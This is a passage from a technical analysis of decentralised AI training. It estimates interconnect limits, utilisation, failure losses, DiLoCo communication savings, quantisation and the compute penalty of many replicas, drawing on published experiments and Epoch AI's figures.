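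The simulation has fast links among eight chips, but NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes newer racks that join 72. In the bandwidth formula, a group nine times larger with the same chips and the same outside links per chip has nine times the arithmetic speed, while d and b stay the same. This raises the limit 81-fold, to about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This rough calculation uses H100 figures, but it suggests that moving data will not limit the next few generations of centralised training runs. The largest known run in 2024 used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the original limit of 2 × 10²⁸ is 400 times higher, which is about four years of growth at 4.2 times a year.

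### What "ideal conditions" leaves out

*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) presents a web tool that lets readers rerun the model with their own assumptions. The user enters the specifications of a chip, the speed and delay of the links at each level of the network, and the rules by which batch size, data and layers grow. The tool plots the best achievable utilisation against training compute. In one example, Erdil and Besiroglu entered the GTX 580, the gaming chip on which researchers trained a famous image classifier in 2012. They found that 16 million of these chips, costing about $5 billion, could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

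The simulated chips never fail, slow down or repeat calculations to save memory, and every expert gets the same number of tokens. The tool also mostly ignores the network's layout. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a later model of AI hardware, treats the layout as a separate limit, which applies when traffic exceeds what the shared parts of the network can carry. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B had such a bottleneck between groups of 3,072 chips. Chips within a group could communicate at full bandwidth, but the links between groups could carry only a seventh of what the chips could send.

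Llama 3.1 405B's training run was about 500 times smaller than the smallest run for which the tool predicts a serious fall in utilisation on H100s, yet it achieved only 41% utilisation. The tool is therefore more useful for judging how utilisation changes with scale than for predicting its level.

### Measured utilisation

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the utilisation of frontier training at 40% to 70%. Most measurements from actual runs are at or below the bottom of this range. Meta's utilisation fell from 41% to 38% when it trained on long texts. ByteDance, however, achieved 55.2% with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

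Two reports give much lower figures. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% for its main training phase on up to 512 chips, with peaks of 31%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips in steady operation, or 18% including the slow steps after each restart. Beam's figure is probably low partly because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic per token, so communication takes up a larger share of the time.

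Vendors' records are harder to interpret. NVIDIA claims 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip for training DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 system. This would be 73% of the 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion that the Beam report uses for the B300, or 37% of peak if the calculations used 8-bit numbers, which double the peak. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* adds that the test ran on only 256 chips. It also reports that the same system reached 1,088 trillion seven months earlier, in November 2025, so a baseline can improve by half without new hardware.

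Reported utilisation also depends on which operations are counted. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 chips whose reported utilisation rose from 26% to 33% when the count included a forward pass that the chips repeated to save memory, even though the chips ran no faster.

For a dense model on H100s, 40% utilization is a reasonable baseline, but for a mixture-of-experts model on newer chips, 20% to 35% is safer. The constrained run needs the same correction for model type and chip. If someone takes 20% from one source for the large cluster and 40% from another for the small sites, the mismatch alone halves the estimated penalty.

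### Failures

Utilisation usually describes a cluster only while it is running, so it leaves out the time lost when training stops. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 chips, of which 419 were unexpected, or one every three hours. Hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions, though some accounts attribute all 419 to it. Rahman's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours matches the full 419, while counting only hardware failures gives one per 65,000. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on effective training, because automated systems restarted most of the work.

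Failure rates from one cluster do not transfer well to another. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips. That is about one failure per 8,000 chip-hours, six times the rate in the Llama run.

Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows, and restarting takes longer. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a Meta job on about 32,000 chips spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. For 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for effective training. That failure rate is higher per chip than the smaller job's, which was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the smaller job's rate, a 100,000-chip cluster would be interrupted every 50 minutes and, with the same recovery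 time, would train effectively 80% of the time.

Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of the loss by restarting only the replica with the failed chip, while the others continue training. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, which raises effective training time from 44% to 80% at their failure rate. They tested the effect on model quality with only 256 chips and found no significant harm.

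These losses make a cap on chips look less severe, because smaller clusters lose much less time. Without failures, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five months. With failures, they need about six months if the cluster restarts single replicas (80% effective time) and eleven if the whole cluster stops at every failure (44%). ByteDance reached 97% on 9,600 chips over three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 H100s would take about 8 times as long as the large cluster in the first case, but only 4.5 times as long in the second.

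## Time lost while sites exchange data

When a developer spreads a run over several sites, the chips may also lose time waiting while the sites exchange data. The share of time that the sites spend computing is the utilisation between sites. If the chips at each site reach 40% of their peak speed while training but spend a fifth of the run waiting for other sites, the utilisation between sites is 80%, and the run as a whole reaches only 32% of peak speed.

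### The calculation

The estimate takes four steps.

1. Calculate the compute time of one training step, t. This is 6 × active parameters × the tokens that one site processes per step, divided by the combined speed its chips achieve.
2. Calculate the volume of one exchange. Sites usually average their gradients with a ring all-reduce, in which they pass pieces of the gradient around a ring and each site adds its own share. With M sites, each one sends 2 × (1 − 1/M) numbers per parameter. That is one number for two sites and almost two for many sites.
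3. Divide the volume in bits by the bandwidth and add the latency. This gives the exchange time, s.
4. Work out how much of the exchange can overlap with computing.

If the sites exchange data once every H steps, the utilisation between sites is

H × t / (H × t + s) without overlap

H × t / (the larger of H × t and s) with complete overlap

Overlapping computation with data exchange can at most double utilisation, and it does so only when the two take equally long. If the exchange takes ten times as long as the computation, complete overlap raises utilisation from 9% to 10%.

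For example, 16 sites with 16 H100s each might train a model with 58 billion parameters. Each site processes a million tokens per step and has a 100 Mbit/s connection in each direction. Computing a step takes 55 seconds. If the gradients are 16-bit numbers, each site then sends 1.7 trillion bits, which takes 4.8 hours. The utilisation between sites is 0.3%, whether or not communication overlaps with computing.

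For a mixture-of-experts model, the volume depends on all the parameters, not only the active ones, because every expert has gradients to exchange.

### Household links and dedicated fibre

Epoch AI has worked out two cases at opposite extremes. In the first, training DeepSeek-V3 over household connections would take 5,000 years. Epoch AI calculates the number of steps by dividing 14.8 trillion training tokens by batches of 63 million. Each exchange involves two 32-bit numbers for each of the 671 billion parameters, or 43 trillion bits, which take 8.3 days to send at 60 Mbit/s. If the computing for one step took 20 seconds, utilisation between sites would be 0.003%, and faster chips would not noticeably shorten the run.

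The other case is the 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, all near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Epoch AI imagines 3.7 million chips training a mixture-of-experts model on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs 1.8 million steps. For the run to finish in 100 days, each step can take at most about 4.8 seconds.

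The sites form a 4,800 km ring, and neighbouring sites are joined by links that carry 6 Pbit/s (6 million Gbit/s) in each direction. Because the sites send data both ways around the ring, each link carries only about one number per parameter in each direction. At 16 bits per number, that is 1.15 Pbit, which takes 190 milliseconds to send. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. The exchange therefore adds less than 5% to the length of the run even if none of it overlaps with computing, and utilisation between sites is 96%.

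A 6 Pbit/s link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it is affordable over land. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches another $120 million. Together they would add about 0.5% to the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centres, and a smaller share if the price of the chips is included.

The 96% utilisation depends on the very large batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. With DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens, the run would need 17 times as many steps. Each step would involve 0.27 seconds of computing, and utilisation would fall to 56% if computing and data exchange did not overlap. Faster links or partial overlap could recover some of that loss.

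### Exchanging data less often

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets sites train for many steps between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) describes one round as follows.

1. All sites start with the same model.
2. Each site trains its replica for H steps on its own data with an ordinary optimiser. During these inner steps, the sites exchange nothing.
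3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives the change that its training has produced.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. A second, outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the old model. Every site copies the result and begins the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites end the inner steps at 0.90 and 0.94. The parameter has fallen by 0.10 at one site and 0.06 at the other, an average of 0.08, so averaging the two replicas would give 0.92. The outer optimiser instead multiplies the average change by a learning rate and adds momentum, which is a share of the updates from earlier rounds. The parameter then moves further if several rounds have pushed it in the same direction.

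Each exchange transfers as much data as in ordinary data parallelism, but exchanges happen only once every H steps. With H = 100, the 16 sites in the example compute for 1.5 hours and then exchange data for 4.8 hours, which raises utilisation from 0.3% to 24%. But the replicas diverge between exchanges, which can make the model learn less from the same data.

Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that sites need for a given utilisation. Their results for Llama 3.1 405B, in Gbit/s, are:

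| Method | 50% utilisation | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 126.5 | 222.3 | 323.8 | 323.8 |
| DiLoCo, H = 10 | 19.3 | 72.0 | 184.2 | 268.3 |
| DiLoCo, H = 50 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 59.6 | 184.2 |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 33.9 | 126.5 |
| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 13.3 | 59.6 |

DiLoCo with H = 100 sends 100 times less data than data parallelism, but it reduces the bandwidth needed for 80% utilisation by a factor of only 30. The reason appears to be that data parallelism can exchange data during computation, whereas sites in plain DiLoCo cannot start the next round until the merged model arrives. At 324 Gbit/s, sending 405 billion 16-bit numbers once takes 20 seconds of a 26-second step, so the simulated data-parallel run can reach 99% utilisation only by exchanging gradients during the backward pass. For a developer who wants almost no waiting, H = 100 reduces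 the bandwidth needed by a factor of only 2.6.

These figures need adjusting for the length of a step before they are reused. Charles and colleagues assume 26 seconds, but Meta's steps took about six. At Meta's pace, 80% utilisation with H = 100 would take about 32 Gbit/s instead of 7.5. The simulated bandwidths lie on a grid with gaps of around 20%, so they are less precise than their decimals suggest. For two sites and 16-bit numbers, the formula without overlap gives 10 Gbit/s where the table has 7.5, which is reasonable agreement for a calculation of this kind.

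### Sending the model in pieces

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers each, which the sites exchange in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, the sites exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, and the total volume of data stays the same, but the sites no longer have to send everything at once.

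Sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. After τ steps, they receive the averaged change, apply the outer update to that fragment, and blend the result with the parameters they have trained in the meantime. The averaged change is slightly out of date by then, so τ has to stay small.

The sites avoid waiting only if the links meet two conditions. Exchanging the whole model must take less time than H steps of computing, and each fragment must arrive within τ steps. The 16 sites fail the first condition, since their exchange takes 4.8 hours and can overlap with only 1.5 hours of computing. Even complete overlap raises their utilisation only from 24% to 32%.

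Overlap works very well with somewhat faster links. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates reached 95% utilisation with 1 to 5 Gbit/s for models of 1 to 100 billion parameters, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The simulations leave out the links inside each site, so they measure only the time lost waiting for data to move between sites.

Douillard and colleagues also found that larger models can need less bandwidth, because the time to compute a step grows faster than the number of parameters to send. In practice, this depends on how many chips the developer adds. Epoch AI assumes that the cluster grows in proportion to training compute. A model n times larger then takes n times as long to exchange, while the computing time between exchanges shrinks by a factor of n^0.7. Epoch AI applies this to INTELLECT-1, whose machines computed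 for about 38 minutes between 7-minute exchanges (84% utilisation). If exchanges fully overlapped with computing, the same links would allow a model about 2.7 times larger. The limit is not 38/7, or more than five times larger, because computing time shrinks as exchange time grows.

Training methods differ in how much of an exchange they can overlap with computation, and it is easy to assume more than a method permits. Ordinary data parallelism can overlap an exchange only with the rest of the backward pass, plain DiLoCo allows no overlap, and Streaming DiLoCo can overlap the exchange of each fragment with a few steps. A newer method from the startup Pluralis, described in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), can overlap a full exchange with a whole round. Each site starts the next round from its own latest update while the sites average their parameters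 in the background. When the round ends, each site applies its new change to that average. No site uses outdated information, but the sites begin each round with slightly different models, which makes training noisier. Random pairs of sites can average their changes before each update to reduce the noise, though this adds some waiting. The method was tested on models with up to about a billion parameters, so its behaviour at larger scales is uncertain.

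### Making each update smaller

Developers can also send each number with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Douillard and colleagues use a 4-bit format with one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so every number becomes plus or minus a power of two. Each site converts the updates it receives back to 32 bits before adding them up, because adding them in 4 bits would accumulate errors.

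Four bits may be close to the minimum for simple rounding. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) found that 4-bit updates raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by 0.09% compared with 16-bit ones. With 2 bits the loss rose by 32%, and with 1 bit by 83%.

How much compression reduces the data exchanged depends on the starting format and on whether the sites compress both directions of the exchange. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the volume fourfold, and going from 32 bits to 4 cuts it eightfold. If the sites send their changes in 4 bits but receive the average in 16, the volume falls from 32 bits per parameter (16 in each direction) to 20, a reduction of only 1.6 times.

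Using 4-bit numbers in both directions cuts the exchange between the 16 sites from 4.8 hours to 1.2, which raises utilisation without overlap to 56%. If the sites use Streaming DiLoCo with 24 equal fragments, each fragment takes about three minutes to exchange, or a little over three training steps, and finishes before the next is due. Utilisation between sites then approaches 100% on an ordinary 100 Mbit/s connection.

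With H = 500 and 4-bit numbers, the same methods cut the time households would spend exchanging data from 5,000 years to 16 months. Each household would still need nearly 11,000 GB of memory to hold its replica of DeepSeek-V3.

Another way to reduce the data sent is sparsification, in which sites send only some of the entries in each update, either the largest or a random selection. Epoch AI suggests that sending a quarter of the entries as 4-bit numbers would let a run like INTELLECT-1, which used 8-bit numbers, train a model eight times larger over the same links. This is too optimistic if sites send the largest entries, because they must also send the positions of those entries. The positions take at least 0.8 bits per parameter, on top of 1 bit for the values, so the data shrinks by a factor of at most 4.4 rather than eight. With a random selection, sites don't need to send positions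 if they all generate the same random ones. Another problem with sending the largest entries is that each site chooses different ones, so the average of the updates has more non-zero entries than any single update.

Quantisation and sparsification both discard information, and error feedback recovers some of it. Each site stores the difference between the update it computed and the one it sent, then adds this remainder to its next update. Suppose a site can send only whole numbers and one parameter changes by 0.3 in every round. Rounding alone would give 0 every time, so the change would never get through. With error feedback, the site sends 0 in the first round and keeps 0.3. In the second round it has 0.6, so it sends 1 and carries over −0.4. Over many rounds, the updates it sends average 0.3. Each site needs enough memory to store one remainder per parameter.

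### When latency matters

Latency matters when the link could have sent a significant share of the exchange during the delay. The amount it could have sent is the latency multiplied by the bandwidth. On a 100 Mbit/s link with a 20-millisecond delay, this is 2 million bits, which is negligible next to an exchange of hundreds of billions of bits.

In a large ring, the delay grows with the number of sites because each piece of data has to pass through all of them. An ordinary ring all-reduce among M sites takes 2 × (M − 1) hops, so 16 sites need 30 hops and 1,000 sites need about 2,000. At 20 milliseconds per hop, the total delay is 0.6 seconds for 16 sites and about 40 seconds for 1,000. Neither delay matters much if sites exchange data once every hour or two, but 40 seconds would be serious if they exchange gradients at every step. The formula that Charles and colleagues use adds the latency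 only once, regardless of the number of sites, so it gives a lower bound.

Latency matters more when links are very fast. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt case, it accounts for 24 of the 214 milliseconds each exchange takes. Doubling the bandwidth would reduce the exchange to about 119 milliseconds, but no amount of bandwidth could bring it below 24 milliseconds, which is only 0.5% of a 4.8-second step. However, latency remains a severe problem for tensor parallelism between sites.

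### Uneven links and sites that fail

Household connections usually download faster than they upload. In a ring, every site sends as much as it receives, so the upload rate determines the exchange time. Suppose a household uploads at 60 Mbit/s and downloads at 300 Mbit/s. Mistakenly using the download rate would give 1.7 days per exchange instead of Epoch AI's 8.3. If the sites used a central server instead of a ring, each would upload one set of gradients in 4.1 days and download the average in 0.8, for a total of about 5 days, but the server's connection would have to handle every site's traffic.

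Links also differ between sites, and the slowest link limits the speed of a ring. If one of the 16 sites had 20 Mbit/s instead of 100, the exchange in 4-bit numbers would take 6 hours instead of 1.2, and utilisation with complete overlap would fall to 25%, even though the average bandwidth would still be 95 Mbit/s. An estimate should use the slowest link that the developer intends to keep in the run.

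A single failed link can also abort the whole exchange, as Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues point out. If each site is available 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 16 sites are available together 85% of the time. The 625 sites in one of Rahman's examples would all be available together only 0.2% of the time, so a network of that size needs a method that can continue when some sites are unavailable.

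Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, is such a method. A central program, the synchroniser, keeps the merged model and runs on ordinary processors. Each site trains continuously and exchanges fragments with the synchroniser in the background. The synchroniser waits only until a minimum number of sites has sent updates, which can be as low as one. It then waits briefly for others, but only as long as this doesn't delay training. When it averages the updates, it gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens since the last merge. After a long time offline, a site copies a recent model from another site and rejoins.

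The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated a training run on 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed once a year on average, so some chip failed every 26 seconds. With the chips divided into eight groups, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of its capacity on useful training. Ordinary data parallelism spent 58%, even though it could continue without the failed chips. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 88%. The simulated chips failed almost six times as often as those in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, so the difference would be smaller for a cluster as reliable as Meta's.

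The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team describes the comparison as somewhat contrived, because they didn't reserve the extra bandwidth that a developer would when planning a large run over several sites.

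Leaving out slow sites can harm the model. In a test with two types of chip, the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added further random variation in speed. When the synchroniser waited for all eight groups, they spent 84% of their time on useful training. When it waited for only one, with no grace period, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most merges included only one group. Adding the grace period kept useful training time at 100% and brought the score back up to 37.0.

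## Learning lost when replicas train apart

DiLoCo keeps the chips busy by merging the replicas only once every H steps, but the merged model usually has a higher loss than one trained on the same text with an exchange at every step. This gap determines the compute multiplier, m.

### Why merging loses learning

Once replicas have drifted apart, averaging two good ones doesn't necessarily produce a good model. Suppose a tiny model outputs the product of two parameters and the right answer is 4. One replica might arrive at 1 × 4 and another at 4 × 1, but averaging their parameters gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Averaging them earlier, at 1.9 × 2.1 and 2.1 × 1.9, would have given 2 × 2 = 4. Drift therefore does more harm the longer the replicas train apart.

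Drift is only one cause of the lost learning, and with many replicas it may not be the main one. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) merged replicas after every step, which left them no time to drift. With 64 replicas of a model with 178 million parameters, the loss was 9.6% higher than with data parallelism. When they merged every 30 steps, it was 11.4% higher. The two tests used different outer optimisers, so the comparison is rough.

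The rest of the loss arises because DiLoCo averages across replicas after the optimiser's update, whereas data parallelism averages before it. Suppose two replicas have gradients of 6 and −2 for one parameter, so the gradient of the whole batch is 2. Given that average, an optimiser that divides every gradient by its own size would take a step of 1. If it updates each replica separately, the steps are 1 and −1, which average to zero. AdamW, the usual optimiser, is less extreme because it divides by the typical size of recent gradients, but the order still matters.

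Splitting the batch adds to the problem because each of 64 replicas processes only a 64th of the text in a step, which makes its gradient much noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) derives a similar result for a simpler optimiser, showing that several replicas produce noisier updates than one at the same total batch size and learning rates. In the noisiest directions that Belilovsky and colleagues examined, this random error was 5 to 13 times as large as the systematic error.

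### Measurements with up to eight replicas

The main measurements come from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with data parallelism and with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas. Every model got 20 tokens per parameter, so runs of the same size used the same training compute. DiLoCo merged its replicas every 30 steps. For each combination, the researchers tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result.

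They then tested whether the pattern held at 4 and 10 billion parameters, with up to four replicas. Tuning models this large would have cost too much, so they used settings extrapolated from the smaller models. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of data parallelism.

| Parameters | Loss with data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
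| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

(For four replicas at 4 billion parameters, the paper gives 0.18%, but its losses of 2.230 and 2.224 differ by 0.27%.)

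The gap in loss between DiLoCo and data parallelism shrinks steadily as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters, and with two replicas DiLoCo ends up slightly ahead. That lead comes from the outer optimiser's momentum rather than from splitting the run, since DiLoCo with a single replica also beats data parallelism. A developer with one large site could use single-replica DiLoCo too, so it is the fairer baseline. Two replicas do no better than one, with losses of 2.220 and 2.219 respectively at 4 billion parameters and identical losses at 10 billion. With eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters, the gap is 1.5% against single-replica DiLoCo, compared with 1.1% against data parallelism.

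The gap also seems to stop shrinking as models grow. With four replicas, DiLoCo's loss is higher than that of data parallelism by 0.069 at 35 million parameters and by 0.006 at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion. Imperfect settings could be the reason. Charles and colleagues extrapolated the settings in two ways, and at 10 billion parameters the choice between them changed the loss of single-replica DiLoCo by 0.8%, nearly three times the four-replica gap.

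The best total batch size grows with the number of replicas, to about twice as large for eight replicas as for one, so a constrained developer who splits a run can take fewer, larger steps. Overtraining does not seem to hurt DiLoCo more than data parallelism. The differences between the two stayed about the same with up to 16 times the usual amount of text and up to four replicas.

### Longer intervals between merges

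Charles and colleagues also varied H from 1 to 300. Merging at every step (H = 1) gave the worst results. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models. They retuned only the outer learning rate for these runs. The best value was higher for longer intervals, although replicas that have drifted further apart might be expected to need more cautious merging.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) reports exact losses for a model with 178 million parameters and eight replicas. The loss was 2.4% above data parallelism at H = 30, 2.6% at H = 60, 3.3% at H = 120 and 4.4% at H = 240. Cutting communication eightfold therefore almost doubled the gap.

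Results for longer intervals conflict. Epoch AI cites the original DiLoCo experiments, in which 500 steps between merges caused only a small loss of quality. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that DiLoCo's perplexity rose from 18.65 with 100 steps between merges to 22.67 with 500. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by 6.7%. The replicas' starting point may explain part of the difference. According to *DiPaCo* (2024), a later paper from the group behind DiLoCo, the replicas typically start from a model that has already had some ordinary training.

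Small experiments may also exaggerate the harm of a long interval because they contain few merges. With H = 240, the 178-million-parameter run merged its replicas only 28 times in about 6,800 steps. Llama 3.1 405B trained for roughly a million steps, which would allow about 4,000 merges at the same interval.

### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

A gap of 1% in the loss sounds negligible, but the loss falls so slowly with compute that closing the gap can be expensive. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo results up to 2.4 billion parameters:

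L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Here N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. To match a single-replica model with N parameters, a run with M replicas needs a larger model, with N′ parameters, such that

N′^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116 = N^(−0.0985)

which gives N′/N = M^(0.0116/0.0985) = M^0.118. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is proportional to N², so

m = (N′/N)² = M^0.236

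With eight replicas, m is about 1.6. The extra compute goes into a model 1.28 times as large, trained on 1.28 times as much text.

A measured gap in loss can also be converted directly into a compute multiplier. For data parallelism, Charles and colleagues found that loss is proportional to N^(−0.0953), or equivalently to C^(−0.048), where N is model size and C is compute. The multiplier is the ratio of the higher loss to the lower, raised to a power of about 21 (1/0.048). Making up for a loss that is 1% too high therefore requires about 23% more compute.

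Epoch AI uses a simpler rule based on the same paper, in which the penalty for going from one replica to eight is a factor of 1.5. Applying that factor for every further eightfold increase gives about 6 at 10,000 replicas, which Epoch AI itself calls naive. The table extends the other estimates to 10,000 replicas in the same way. Apart from those in Epoch AI's row, the multipliers are calculated from the published losses and formula.

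| Basis | m with 8 replicas | m with 10,000 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at 35 million parameters | 2.2 | 35 |
| Joint formula | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Epoch AI's rule | 1.5 | 6 |
| Gap at 2.4 billion parameters | 1.25 | 2.7 |

The estimates differ mainly because they refer to models of different sizes. The joint formula gives the same percentage gap at every size, so it averages over measured gaps that shrink as models grow. Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 is close to what the measured gap gives at about 335 million parameters. If the gap keeps shrinking with size, both the formula and Epoch AI's factor overstate the penalty for a frontier model with eight replicas.

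### How well the formulas extrapolate

Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate formula for each number of replicas. In these formulas, the loss falls slightly faster with model size when there are more replicas, so DiLoCo eventually overtakes data parallelism. This happens at about 4 billion parameters with four replicas and about 10 billion with eight. At 10 billion parameters, the formulas predict that the loss with four replicas will be about 0.35% lower than with data parallelism. In the test, it was 0.29% higher.

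The formulas aren't accurate enough to resolve such a small difference. At 10 billion parameters, they predict that both losses fall between 2.01 and 2.02, but the measured values were 2.090 and 2.096. Errors of 3% to 4% are respectable for an extrapolation, but they are about ten times larger than the gap. The crossing point depends on the difference between two nearly equal exponents, −0.0992 and −0.0953, so rounding them to four decimals is enough to put it anywhere between 2 and 7 billion parameters.

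The joint formula has the opposite defect. It makes eight replicas 2.4% worse than one at every model size, so more replicas can never do as well as fewer. Charles and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. Two add an irreducible loss, E, to a product or power of N and M, and the third also adds the effect of M as a separate term. They fitted each formula to the smaller models and calculated its average error at 2.4 billion parameters.

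| Formula for the loss | Average error | Effect of splitting as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| A × N^α × M^β | 0.44% | Percentage gap and multiplier stay the same |
| A × N^α × M^β + E | 0.35% | Percentage gap shrinks, multiplier stays the same |
| A × N^(α + β × M) + E | 0.25% | Multiplier rises |
| A × N^α + B × M^β + E | 0.43% | Absolute gap stays the same, multiplier rises |

These errors are too favourable, because Charles and colleagues used the 2.4-billion-parameter losses to choose among candidate fits. In a test that left those losses out, the first formula missed by 1.2% on average. Even the best error in the table, 0.25%, is as large as the gap for four replicas at 2.4 billion parameters. The formula with that error has M in the exponent, so with enough replicas the exponent turns positive and the formula predicts higher loss for larger models than for smaller ones. None of the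 four formulas allows a run with more replicas to overtake one with fewer as the model grows.

The conversion also depends on the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. A gap of 1%, or 0.02, is nearly 7% of the remaining 0.3. If this reducible part is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, as in the Chinchilla study, m is about 1.5 instead of 1.23.

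Assuming the same irreducible loss of 1.7 for the models of Charles and colleagues, the multiplier for eight replicas falls from about 1.8 at 35 million parameters to 1.4 at 2.4 billion. It falls from 2.2 to 1.25 if no irreducible loss is assumed. The penalty still shrinks with size when the 1.7 is included, but much less. The assumed value matters more for larger models, whose loss is closer to it. A shrinking percentage gap is therefore weak evidence that splitting a frontier run would carry almost no penalty.

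### More than 16 replicas

Both rules for 10,000 replicas assume that each doubling of the replicas raises the loss by the same percentage. Measurements by Charles and colleagues contradict this. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one replica to two raised the loss by 0.3%, going from two to four by 0.4%, and going from four to eight by 0.8%.

Horoi and colleagues extended the series to 128 replicas. They believed earlier work had stopped at about 16 to 20, although *DiPaCo* mentions experiments with up to 64. Their results for a model with 178 million parameters and H = 30 are below. The multipliers again use the power of 21.

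| Replicas | Loss above data parallelism | m from the measured gap | m from the joint formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.4% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 4.3% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 6.8% | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 10.9% | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| 128 | 16.5% | 24 | 3.1 |

The joint formula fits these independent results well at eight replicas, but at 128 its estimate of the penalty is too low by a factor of almost eight. The measured penalty with 64 replicas is already as high as the formula gives for 10,000. *LACCO* (2026) reports a similar rise for a model with 134 million parameters, whose loss increased by 6.9% between 2 and 16 replicas.

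These experiments used harsher conditions than a well-planned run would. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at 524,000 tokens, so each of 128 replicas processed only about 4,000 tokens per step, or two text windows. Charles and colleagues let the batch grow with the number of replicas, which should help. The gap is also smaller for larger models. With 512 million parameters, a batch of 2 million tokens and 64 replicas, it was 8.7%, for a multiplier of about 6, though the larger batch may account for some of this improvement.

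A frontier run with 10,000 replicas would have the same shortage of text per replica. A batch of 16 million tokens, like Meta's, would leave each replica 1,600 tokens, a fifth of the text window Meta used. Giving every replica one full window would take a batch of about 80 million tokens, more than twice the critical batch size estimated for a run of that length. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data parallelism does, but the evidence comes from runs with at most eight replicas. A multiplier of 6 to 9 for thousands of replicas is therefore a guess, and the true value could well be higher with standard DiLoCo.

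### Better optimisers

Much of this penalty comes from AdamW, and newer methods avoid part of it. MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon as the inner optimiser. Muon gives the independent directions of each update roughly equal strength. IsoLoCo, from Horoi and colleagues, does something similar to the merged update without changing the inner optimiser. With 128 replicas, IsoLoCo reduced the gap from 16.5% to 9.7%, which lowers the multiplier from 24 to about 7. Using Muon and IsoLoCo together was slightly better still.

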